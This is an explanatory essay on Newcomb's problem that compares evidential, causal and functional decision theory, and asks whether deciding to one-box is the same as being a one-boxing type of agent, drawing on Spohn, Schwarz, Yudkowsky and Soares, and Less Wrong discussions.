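# Whether Deciding on an Action Is the Same as Being an Agent of a Given Type

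## Newcomb's problem and what "agent type" can mean

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In it, a predictor forecasts how someone will choose and, before she makes the choice, either rewards her or doesn't based on that forecast. The reward therefore goes to people for being a certain type of agent, but all that is left for the agent to do is decide, and decision theorists disagree about how deciding relates to being that type of agent.

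Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the case exact numbers in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces an open box that visibly holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in cases like this has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the closed box if he forecast one-boxing, left it empty if he forecast two-boxing, and then went away. The agent knows all this.

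| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the forecast determines whether the agent can get the million, and the forecast is based on something about the agent that could be examined beforehand. *Why one-box?*, a post on the web forum Less Wrong, calls this the "agent type". The post imagines a two-boxer who grants that the one-boxing type is the winning type but still holds that two-boxing is the winning decision. That position makes sense only if type and decision are separate enough for the one-boxing type to win while the decision to one-box loses. Several commenters thought they were not that separate.

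### Two rules for choosing

Both of the main theories tell an agent to pick the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much she wants an outcome, and in Newcomb's problem dollars can stand in for it. To find an act's expected utility, she lists the states the world might be in, takes the utility of doing the act in each state, weights it by how probable the state is if she does the act, and adds up:

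EU(A) = P(S₁ if A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ if A) × U(A and S₂) + …

The dispute is over the word "if". An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the word is needed. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accordingly limits the traditional method, which weights outcomes by the plain probabilities of the states, to cases where the states are independent of the acts. The student's case doesn't meet this condition because whether he passes depends on whether he studies.

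The forecast in Newcomb's problem is hard to classify by this test because it is causally independent of the act but probabilistically dependent on it. Taking one box does not cause a forecast of one-boxing, since the predictor has already made the forecast. But someone who learned that the agent had taken one box would become 99% confident that the predictor had forecast it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. On this theory "the probability of S if A" is the conditional probability P(S | A), which is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. (The division works only if the probability of A is above zero, so the agent must not be certain beforehand that she won't do A.) Learning that she had one-boxed would make it 99% probable that the closed box is full. Learning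 that she had two-boxed would make it 1% probable. So:

EU(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

EU(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. (Yudkowsky and Soares once print $999,000 for the first sum, but this is a slip, and a few pages later they give $990,000 for the same probabilities.) Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing even when the predictor is right only 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

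As Schmidtz and Wright note, Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that "right 99% of the time" could just as naturally mean that 99% of the people the predictor expects to one-box do so. The calculations above rely on the converse, that the predictor expected one-boxing from 99% of the people who one-box. The two percentages can differ. Suppose he forecasts one-boxing for 100 people and two-boxing for 900, and 99% of each group act as forecast. Then 99 people in the first group one-box, as do 9 in the second. Of those 108 one-boxers, only 99, about 92%, find the box full. Writers on the problem usually stipulate the second reading.

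Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the action whose causal effects are best in expectation. Its defenders object that a conditional probability measures evidence, and that one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss does nothing to the second. What the agent needs to know, on their view, is how probable the state would be if she were to do the act. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that the sum should use the probability of the conditional "if A were done, S would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked the suggestion out in print in 1978. Nothing the agent does now alters the forecast, so this probability is the same for both acts. Call p her probability that the closed box is full:

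EU(one-box) = p × $1,000,000

EU(two-box) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is, which is Nozick's dominance argument in numbers. Some sample values show where the theories recommend different choices.

| Probability p that the closed box is full | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
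| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Under CDT, the agent compares two figures in the same row. Under EDT, she compares the $990,000 at the bottom of the one-boxing column with the $11,000 at the top of the two-boxing column, because the probability she assigns to the box being full differs between the two acts.

A CDT agent who knows herself well expects to two-box, so she expects the predictor to have foreseen it. Her p is therefore close to 0.01 and her expected winnings are about $11,000, although ninety-nine times in a hundred she would get only $1,000. EDT gives the same expected value for two-boxing. The theories differ on the expected value of one-boxing, which is $990,000 according to EDT and $10,000 according to CDT.

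### What an intervention cuts

CDT needs an account of what an act influences, and causal graphs provide one. Each node in a causal graph is a variable, and each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Yudkowsky and Soares use Judea Pearl's version.

The graph for Newcomb's problem has a node for the agent's predisposition, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction leads in turn to the contents of the closed box. The act and the contents both lead to the outcome, which has a utility. No arrow joins the act and the prediction. They are correlated because the predisposition causes both, much as a falling barometer and a storm are correlated because low pressure causes both.

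An intervention sets one variable by hand. Pearl writes it as do(Act = one-box). In her model of the situation, the agent sets the act to "one-box" and deletes the arrow from the predisposition to the act, because the predisposition no longer causes the act. She then recomputes everything downstream of the act, which here means the outcome and its utility. The predisposition, the prediction and the contents of the box keep the probabilities they had. She does the same with do(Act = two-box) and compares the results. This is CDT's calculation, with the same p for both acts.

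Ordinary conditioning keeps the arrow from predisposition to act. An onlooker who learns that the agent one-boxed can therefore infer the predisposition that probably produced the act, and from that infer the prediction and the contents of the box. This inference is why the evidential calculation uses the 99% figure. Suppose an agent always acts on her predisposition and is 50% confident that it is a one-boxing one. Before she acts, her probability that the closed box is full is 50%. If she conditions on one-boxing, it rises to 99%, and if she conditions on two-boxing, it falls to 1%. If she intervenes on the act, it stays at 50% whichever act she chooses.

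Yudkowsky and Soares draw a second diagram, for their evidential agent, in which an arrow runs from the act to the predisposition. The arrow represents a correlation in the agent's beliefs. They warn that the diagram is not a causal graph, so the arrow does not mean that her act causes her predisposition.

The surgery allows combinations of predisposition, prediction and act that are rare or impossible in the uncut graph. After do(Act = two-box), there is some probability that the agent is predisposed to one-box, that the predictor predicted one-boxing, and that she still takes both boxes. Whether an agent should give such a combination any weight depends in large part on what the "predisposition" node represents.

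### Four senses of "agent type"

An agent's type is whatever feature of her the prediction is based on. Several different things fit that description, and a claim about "the type" can be true of one and false of another.

The most concrete of these senses is her brain state at the time of the prediction. This is the physical condition of one person at one moment, and the predictor might have scanned it. *Why one-box?* seems to use something like this sense when it describes the agent's type "at time of prediction" as an influence on her winnings apart from her decision. In this sense, her type is already in the past when she decides, so she cannot change it.

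A predictor cares less about the agent's neurons than about the procedure they carry out, so her type may instead be her algorithm, the steps by which she gets from what she believes and wants to an action. An algorithm isn't tied to a particular time or place, so two brains can run the same one, and so can a brain and a predictor's detailed model of it. Yudkowsky and Soares use a more abstract notion, the decision function, which is the function from situations to actions that the agent's reasoning computes. Two calculators that add correctly compute the same function even if they go through different steps.

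The type may also be her policy, a complete rule that assigns an action to every situation she might observe. Schmidtz and Wright state part of theirs. If they were unsure how the setup worked and could not rule out that their choice influenced the prediction, they would take only the closed box. If the closed box then became transparent, they would take both. Someone who would still leave the $1,000 after seeing the million makes the same choice in the first situation but has a different policy.

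A decision function written out for every situation amounts to a policy. When an agent deliberates, she can ask what her function should output in the case in front of her, or she can compare whole policies at once. Yudkowsky and Soares say they formally prefer the second approach, and that it changes nothing in the cases they discuss.

The last type is the behavioural type, the class of all agents who would choose a given action in a given situation, however they reach that choice. "One-boxer" in everyday use names a behavioural type. Agents of the same behavioural type may have little else in common. To make a different point, Yudkowsky and Soares invent a rule of always choosing the action that comes first in the alphabet. If the options are called "one-box" and "two-box", an agent following this rule one-boxes, as does an agent following EDT. If the options were relabelled so that the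 name for two-boxing came first, the alphabetical agent would two-box and the EDT agent would still one-box.

If an agent's reasoning is deterministic, her algorithm fixes her policy, and her policy fixes her behavioural type in any one situation. Nobody can work back the other way. The brain state fits less neatly into this order because it has a date. It may settle which algorithm she was running when the predictor looked, but if she has since changed how she thinks about such problems, it need not settle which one she is running now. (A good enough predictor would have foreseen the change, but then his forecast rests on more than the algorithm she had at the time.)

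The predictor may scan a brain or model an algorithm, but he fills the box according to the action he expects. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that how the agent arrives at the action makes no difference to him. An alphabetical agent would find the million there if he predicted its action correctly, just as an evidential agent would.

### Types and tokens

"Type" also has a use in this literature that is unrelated to kinds of agent. It comes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished types from tokens. A token is a particular thing or event with its own place and time, and a type is the general item of which tokens are instances. For example, the phrase "the cat and the dog" contains five word tokens but only four word types, because "the" occurs twice.

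The distinction between types and tokens also applies to acts and computations. When an agent reaches for the closed box at noon on Tuesday, that event is one token of the type one-boxing, and everyone else who has one-boxed has produced another. Similarly, if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048, they perform two token computations of the same sum. Tampering with the Paris display changes only that token, so the Tokyo display still reads 7336. But supposing that the sum itself were different requires supposing that both displays would show a different number.

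Yudkowsky and Soares use the distinction to explain functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision function wherever anything computes or models that function. They write that a CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action is a", while an FDT agent intervenes on the type. The FDT agent asks what would follow if her present decision process came to a different conclusion, which Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly distinguish from asking what would follow if she used a different process. Intervening on the type therefore does not mean choosing what kind of agent to be.

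Kinds of agent and types of act are easy to confuse because a behavioural type of agent is defined by how its members would act. A one-boxer, for example, is a person who would one-box if placed in front of the boxes. But the instances of an act type are acts, not the agents who perform them.

### Four claims about decision and type

Some writers claim that deciding to one-box is the same as being a one-boxer. One commenter on *Why one-box?* says that the only self an agent controls is the one deciding whether to one-box or, "equivalently, whether to be a one-boxer".

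Yudkowsky and Soares claim a logical connection between distinct things. If an agent's type is its decision function, the type entails the decision, because a function that outputs "one-box" on a given input does so by logical necessity. The act and the prediction are separate events, possibly years apart, but they must agree to the extent that the predictor is right about the function.

Causal decision theorists hold that the agent's act and the predictor's forecast are linked only by a common cause. Her beliefs and desires, or the brain state that holds them, caused the forecast and now cause her act. Her act influences neither her type nor the forecast.

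Evidential decision theorists can accept that causal story. They hold that the decision is evidence of the agent's type, and that she should take this evidence into account when she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential agent who reasons, "Conditional on one-boxing, I very likely have a one-boxing predisposition", and takes one box.

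## The claim that deciding and being a type are one thing

The claim that deciding to one-box is the same as being a one-boxer starts from the fact that nobody can be a one-boxer and then take both boxes. In the discussion under *Why one-box?*, one commenter imagines an agent who reasons that the money is either in the box already or not, so her choice can't affect it. The commenter grants that she is right about the box, but argues that her brain's wiring already contained the information that she would think this and find it convincing, and that a predictor can examine wiring. The commenter concludes that choosing to one-box is "the same as being the type of agent who'll one ...", and that the distinction between type and decision is "artificial".

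Another commenter argues that an agent can't be a one-boxer while the predictor is looking and then decide to take both boxes. The commenter points out that "I'll just decide differently" is itself a procedure for deciding, so an agent who follows it was running a two-boxing algorithm all along, including when the predictor examined her. If every decision comes from some algorithm, and the algorithm is the type, no decision can depart from the type.

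The poster of *Why one-box?* responded by defining both terms. A decision, as two-boxers use the word, is something like a proposition that the agent can make true or false at will. Her type is whatever the predictor relied on, such as her brain state at the time. The poster asked why anyone should think these were the same, since two-boxing can entail being a two-boxer without being identical to it. The commenter who had called the distinction artificial replied that "the same" had meant only that neither could be true while the other was false. This claim is weaker, and whether it is correct depends on what "type" means.

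### What one decision settles

Write f for the agent's decision function, x for the situation she faces and a for the action she settles on. Her decision is the fact that f(x) = a. Her behavioural type is the class of all decision functions that output a in x:

T(x, a) = {g : g(x) = a}

Saying that f belongs to this class is another way of writing f(x) = a. So deciding on a in x always puts the agent in T(x, a), and an agent in T(x, a) who faces x always decides on a. (The words "who faces x" matter a little. Someone who would have one-boxed but never meets a predictor is in the class without ever making the decision.)

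Policies don't match decisions in this way. Two agents, Ada and Bea, might face three situations. Situation x is the usual Newcomb's problem. In y, the closed box is transparent and they can see the million inside. In z, which comes from the same online discussion, the "predictor" is a con man who tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box and has been right so far by luck. Ada and Bea know this about him.

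| Situation | Ada | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| x: reliable predictor, closed box | one box | one box |
| y: reliable predictor, million visible | both boxes | one box |
| z: coin toss, closed box | both boxes | both boxes |

Ada and Bea make the same decision in x but have different policies. With two actions and three situations, there are 2³ = 8 possible policies, and four of them involve taking one box in x. Seeing an agent take one box in x rules out the other four but doesn't show which of these four the agent has. With two actions in each of n situations, a single decision is compatible with 2ⁿ⁻¹ policies.

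Even a complete policy does not determine which algorithm an agent uses, so it does not determine the agent's brain state either. An EDT agent would arrive at Ada's column by calculating conditional expected utilities. In y, for example, the agent already knows that the box is full, so the expected payoff is $1,000 higher conditional on taking both boxes. Another agent might have memorized the same three answers and be unable to calculate anything.

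| Sense of "type" | Does the type settle the decision? | Does the decision settle the type? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain state when the predictor looked | Only together with what happens to her afterwards | No |
| Algorithm | Yes, if it is deterministic and she still runs it | No |
| Policy | Yes, if she still has it | No |
| Behavioural type in x | Yes | Yes |

Only the behavioural type passes the commenter's test.

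### Whether facts that must go together are one fact

Even for the behavioural type, it is a further question whether type and decision are a single fact. One way to count propositions is to treat each as the set of possible cases in which it is true. Among agents who face x, "she decides to one-box" and "she is a one-boxer" are true in exactly the same cases, so they count as one proposition. But this method also counts "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many primes" as one proposition, because both are true in every possible case, even though proving one does not prove the other.

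On a finer way of counting, two facts are distinct if one holds because of the other. Another commenter in the discussion writes that "one-boxing is what constitutes being a one-boxer". Unlike identity, constitution runs in one direction. The agent belongs to the class because of what she does in x, not the other way around.

The commenter who had called the distinction artificial eventually agreed to treat deciding and being a type as "at least conceptually distinct" and offered a different argument, that being a one-boxer causes both the money to be in the box and the agent to one-box. With this common-cause explanation, the commenter gives up the identity claim, because a decision can't cause itself.

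### Properties that seem to differ

If a decision and a type are one thing, then whatever is true of one must be true of the other. Opponents of the identity claim can therefore look for a property that only one of the two has.

One such property is when they exist. The predictor examined the agent's type yesterday, and the agent decides today. A later comment on *Why one-box?* considers a player who is a two-boxer when the predictor looks, then reads arguments on the forum and takes one box. The commenter argues that she was a one-boxer in the making, because she was already the kind of person who would look up such arguments and find them convincing, so her choice reveals what type she was all along. This is right in the behavioural sense, just as it was already true on Monday that Tuesday's winning horse would win. But if a choice reveals a type, it is evidence of that type. And the player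 was open to persuasion because of some feature of her brain that existed before she decided.

Deciding and being a type also seem to differ in control, because the agent controls her decision but not what her brain was like yesterday. The identity theorist can reply that, by the poster's own definition, a decision is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. "I belong to T(x, one-box)" fits that definition, since she makes it true by taking one box, so she does control her behavioural type. But she still can't control her brain's past state, which is what the two-boxer had in mind.

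Many types can produce the same act, as Ada and Bea do in x, but this is an easier problem for the identity theorist, who can group all the functions that output a in x and call the group the type. This works for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the box based only on the action he predicts. If he also considered what people would do in y, Ada and Bea would have to count as different types even though they make the same decision in x.

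Accidental choices are a harder case for this claim. *Involuntary one-boxers*, a post on Less Wrong, describes a world where everyone has occasional muscle spasms and people choose by pressing one of two buttons. The predictor can foresee the spasms. Some people who mean to two-box twitch, hit the one-box button and get the million. According to the post, they are one-boxers whatever they were disposed to do, because being a one-boxer just means one-boxing.

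One reader of the post added two cases. Adam believes in one-boxing and often argues for it, but since a stroke he misperceives the controls and reliably presses the two-box button when he means to press the one-box button. Bob is a left-handed baby in a high chair who flails at the buttons and reliably hits the one-box button first. The predictor correctly forecasts both results.

These cases support identifying a person's type with her *act*, but count against identifying it with her decision. Bob one-boxes without deciding anything, and Adam decides to one-box but fails to do it. The identity theorist could insist that f covers only the outputs of an agent's reasoning, which would exclude a spasm. But then a predictor who forecasts button presses is no longer forecasting f(x), and what Adam and Bob win doesn't depend on their decision functions. The distinction makes no practical difference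 for people who always do what they decide to do.

### What identity would mean for CDT

The poster also noticed that if the identity claim were true, causal decision theory would recommend one-boxing. The argument takes three steps:

1. The agent's type caused the forecast.
2. Her decision is her type.
3. So her decision caused the forecast, and through it the contents of the closed box.

Under CDT, she counts everything her decision causes, so she would get the same figures as under EDT. One-boxers would then have no reason to reject CDT's rule for choosing. They would need a new theory of what a decision is, and the poster asked why they presented their view as a new decision theory instead.

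One commenter answered that a new idea of decision itself requires a new decision theory. The phrase "at will", this commenter complained, hides a black box. If the predictor is accurate, a causal arrow must run into that box from the agent's brain state, and CDT assumes that no arrow points at a decision. This seems wrong about CDT. The poster had already explained that two-boxers can agree that decisions have causes, and that they cut the arrows into a decision only to work out what it affects. If the decision came before the forecast and caused it, cutting the arrows into the decision would leave the arrow from decision to forecast in place, and CDT would still recommend one box. (A further commenter replied that type and decision are distinct but logically dependent, which is where functional decision theory begins.)

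The argument's main weakness is that "type" changes its meaning between the first step and the second. A physical condition, such as the agent's brain state, caused the forecast. Her decision goes together with her behavioural type, which is a class of functions, and belonging to a class doesn't cause anyone to put money in a box. To repair the argument, someone would have to find a state that both caused the forecast and deserves to be called her decision.

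### Spohn's early decision

Wolfgang Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that there is such a state and that causal decision theorists should therefore one-box. He had been a two-boxer since 1976. Two-boxers usually explain their poor winnings by saying that the problem rewards irrationality, and Spohn accepted this until it began to sound "self-pitying" to him.

His argument depends on a distinction between actions and decisions that he thinks most of the literature blurs. In a causal graph, an action node stands for what the agent does, such as taking a box. A decision node stands for the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to perform the action. The decision causes the action, but it can also have other effects. People's intentions often show in their faces before they act, for example.

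Spohn introduces the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 to form the intention, by midnight, of drinking a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain-reading device checks her intention, and the money depends only on the result. She can foresee that by noon she will have no reason left to drink, so it seems she can't honestly form the intention.

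Spohn draws one graph for an agent who puts off deciding until noon. Her decision affects only whether she drinks, so she should decide not to. In his other graph, she decides before midnight, and her decision causes both the device's reading and the drinking. In that case she should decide to drink, because $10,000 outweighs a few bad hours. Being decided, in Spohn's sense, includes refusing to reconsider, so she drinks at noon.

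Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. Ellery Eells had argued in 1982 that an unknown factor causes both the prediction and the agent's decision. He concluded that the agent should two-box, because once she knows her own beliefs and desires, she learns nothing more about that factor from her act. Spohn's "shamefully simple" alternative is that the decision itself is the common cause of the prediction and the later act. A decision to one-box then helps put the million in the box without anything causing an earlier event. On this view, the decision is the agent's type in the poster's sense, because the predictor detected it, and the act is a separate, later event.

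Spohn denies that this is EDT under another name, using smoking as his example. Suppose that smoking is harmless but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. EDT is often thought to advise against smoking here, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Spohn says that a person with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he says that a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. For him, an act's value as evidence matters only when the agent's own decision is the common cause of the act and the outcome.

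Most of the paper is about how to convert a graph with a decision node back into an ordinary one that contains only the act and its surroundings. When Spohn removes a common cause from a causal graph, its two effects are still correlated, so he normally draws an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. Here the arrow would run from the prediction to the act. But an agent who is choosing an act deletes the arrows into it, so the correlation would disappear. For decision nodes, Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction instead. He calls this a "shadow arrow" and means it to represent the missing common cause, not backwards causation.

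The recommendation depends on the direction of the arrow between act and prediction. If it ran from prediction to act, the agent would delete it, and two-boxing would be worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, as in CDT's usual calculation. The agent keeps an arrow from act to prediction, so the chance that the box is full differs between the two acts, and the recommendation is to one-box, as it is under EDT.

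Spohn makes the exception because he thinks the side effects of a decision should count equally whether they occur before or after the act. Under the normal procedure, the act would keep its link to later side effects and lose its link to earlier ones, although the causal structure is the same in both cases. This is a good reason if the agent really did decide early. If she can still make up her mind at the boxes, her decision there has no influence on the prediction.

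In the usual story, the agent first hears the rules when she is standing in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that she may start deliberating then without deciding then. Perhaps she was committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and discovers the commitment by deliberating. He compares this to beliefs that people hold without ever considering them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa.

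Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account, and it seems to be. The belief about polar bears follows from a person's other beliefs, but a commitment to one-boxing would follow from an agent's being rational only if one-boxing were already the rational choice, and the graph that makes it rational assumes that she has already decided. An agent with no prior commitment is more like the person who puts off deciding about the toxin until noon, so by Spohn's reasoning about that case, she should take both boxes.

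### Objections to the early decision

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also argue for one-boxing, and they single out Spohn's argument as the only earlier one that bears directly on theirs. They think of a decision as extended in time, like a golf swing. Golf instructors insist on a good follow-through, even though it can't affect the ball, which has already gone. But a golfer who intends to stop short swings differently from the start. If she has a sore shoulder and plans to stop as soon as the ball leaves the club, she will hit one bad shot after another.

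Viger and colleagues treat everything from the predictor's interview to the choice of boxes as one unit, because a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together over time. They therefore deny that a one-boxer would have won $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes. The golf-swing analogy shows that planning to stop a swing short is a bad idea. But a golfer who planned a full swing, and whose shoulder starts to hurt only once the ball is in the air, loses nothing by stopping. A two-boxer would say that her position at the boxes is like this golfer's.

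Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, doubts that Spohn's agent makes a decision when she takes the box. He agrees that someone who knows beforehand that she will face the problem should bind herself to one-boxing if she can. But he thinks this turns her later self into an automaton that carries out a plan, so she one-boxes without *deciding* to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder version of this position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, and the later act is still free but irrational.

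Spohn could accept part of Schwarz's objection. He too thinks that a committed agent has finished deciding before reaching the boxes, and he points out that people often go to bed with a plan and carry it out the next morning. A commitment is harder to call a decision if the agent has never heard of the problem it is supposed to settle. Schwarz takes Spohn to be recommending that people commit to one-boxing even if they don't know that they will ever face Newcomb's problem, and he argues that this might not benefit them.

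His counterexample is a game called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon fills the opaque box if she thinks the player would two-box in the *original* Newcomb's problem, and leaves it empty if she thinks the player would one-box there. Everyone should take both boxes in this game. If the demon is right, people disposed to two-box in the original problem collect $1,001,000, and people disposed to one-box collect $1,000. Nobody can say which disposition is better to have without knowing which game is more likely.

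A reader objected that people constantly reward one another for being trustworthy, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and their reputation, so everyday cases may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. If he is right, rationality alone doesn't commit anyone to one-boxing in advance, and Spohn can't assume that a rational agent had already decided to one-box.

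A commenter on the Less Wrong post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* hoped that Spohn hadn't just changed causal decision theory (CDT) and kept the name, and eight pages into his paper thought that the result could reasonably count as a version of CDT. In a separate post, Schwarz discusses a suggestion by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour that would make the label less important. They propose that everyone should calculate with conditional probabilities, and that CDT and EDT disagree only about whether to regard the agent's act as an intervention. The poster similarly suggested that the two sides could share a rule for choosing and differ over what a decision is.

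*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, derives one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model instead of using his reflexive graphs. If such knowledge can connect the choice to the forecast, one-boxers don't need to posit a decision made early enough to cause both.

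## Distinct but logically tied: functional decision theory

In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent's choice and the predictor's forecast of it are distinct but logically linked, and the link doesn't depend on an early decision that causes both. The agent's reasoning computes a function, and the predictor has worked out what that function outputs, so the choice and the forecast can differ only if the predictor errs or something interferes with the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence.

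### Two calculators

Someone who sees a calculator add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure what any other working calculator will display for the same sum. She can't be completely sure, because a cosmic ray might have struck the circuit. But her inference doesn't require either calculator to influence the other. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. (They speak of the function as a separate thing for convenience, and take no position on what functions ultimately are.)

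Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and one by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. The displays would agree, even though the calculators have no shared history to explain it. The example is a reply to a causal theorist who might suspect that any two calculators on Earth agree because of a common cause, since they share a good deal of history.

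Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. If it had displayed something else, she would have written something else, so her note depends on the calculator in both senses. Coincidences create neither kind of dependence. Her calculator and one in Tokyo may both be pink, but if she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

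In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, the representation always yields the action she takes. If the representation is imperfect, the dependence between its output and her action is weaker but doesn't disappear, as with a calculator that occasionally fails.

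This link is only partly logical, because logic determines what the agent's function outputs, but the agent has to learn from the predictor's methods or record that he bases his forecast on that function. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, apply the idea even to a predictor who doesn't model anyone. In their example, Death finds people by looking them up in an appointment book. If the book is reliable, they say, its entry for a person depends on what her decision procedure outputs. This example goes further than the one with the calculators, because Death himself computes nothing.

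### Where the agent intervenes

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as two versions of one formula:

CDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under the supposition after the bar. The operator "do" is Pearl's intervention, as before. The CDT agent applies it to her physical act. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, sums up the FDT alternative as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The FDT agent applies the operator to the output of her decision function and recomputes whatever depends on that output, including her act.

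FDT appears on both sides of the second formula. On the right, "FDT(P, G, x)" is only the agent's name for a variable in her model, and its value is the result of the calculation she is now doing. The formula isn't circular, because she can use the name without knowing the result, just as a student can write "let n be the answer" before solving an exercise. A theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to build a model that contains an accurate description of itself in this way.

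The formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent updates her probabilities on what she sees. An FDT agent uses what she sees to pick which variable to set, because her function may have one output for a full box and another for an empty one. The difference doesn't matter in the standard problem, where she can't see into the closed box, but it matters a great deal when both boxes are transparent.

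### Newcomb's problem, step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. In her graph, the output of her decision function has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the closed box, and its contents and her act together determine what she wins.

Fiona first sets the output of her function to "one-box". Her act becomes one-boxing with probability 1. The prediction also depends on the output, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, so the probability that the box is full becomes 0.99:

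EU(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

She then goes back to her original model and sets the output to "two-box". The probability that the box is full becomes 0.01:

EU(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

So Fiona takes one box. EDT gives the same figures, but an EDT agent reaches them by reasoning back from her act to her predisposition. Fiona starts from the function and follows the arrows forward to the act and the prediction separately.

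| Agent | What she supposes | P(box full) for one-boxing | P(box full) for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | She learns that she performs the act | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| CDT | She sets the act by hand | p | p |
| FDT | She sets her function's output by hand | 0.99 | 0.01 |

EDT and FDT differ when an agent is certain what she will do. An EDT agent who is certain that she will two-box can't calculate the value of one-boxing, because that would mean dividing by a probability of zero, so she two-boxes. Fiona, who uses FDT, can set her function's output to either value, however confident she is about what it will be.

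Fiona can follow her own reasoning, so she is nearly certain that she will one-box and 99% certain that the box is full. One might object that she should now take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she is 99% certain only *because* her function outputs "one-box". To consider taking both, she has to suppose that the same function outputs "two-box", in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her act changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same, though she doesn't believe that a signal travels back in time.

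This answer works if "What if I took both boxes?" has to mean "What if my function's output were to take both?" A two-boxer will say that it can also mean "What if my hand now reached for the second box?", and that this latter question is the one she has to answer.

### Timeless decision theory and Drescher

FDT developed out of timeless decision theory (TDT), which also recommends one-boxing. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) adds variables for the outputs of computations to a causal graph and represents the agent's decision as one of these outputs. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he summarizes TDT in one sentence, saying that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she carries out, including in every other place it is run or simulated.

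Yudkowsky tests the theory on a case where EDT and CDT also disagree but where he thinks CDT is right. In this case, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A second study traces the difference to a gene, CGTA, that makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew gum. Chewing gum itself slightly protects against the abscesses.

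| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

(The two studies can't both be exactly right about the same population, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, but this doesn't affect the argument.) On the simplest reading, EDT advises against chewing gum, as it does against smoking in Spohn's example. A timeless agent chews the gum, because whether she has the gene doesn't depend on what her decision function outputs, so her probability of having it is the same whichever output she supposes. If that probability is one half, she has a 48.5% chance of dying if she chews and a 55% chance if she doesn't.

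FDT and its predecessor one-box without treating every correlation as a reason to act. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes how the theory avoids this mistake. The agent takes the starting state of her computation as given. When she supposes a different output, she revises her beliefs about what follows from it but not about what came before it.

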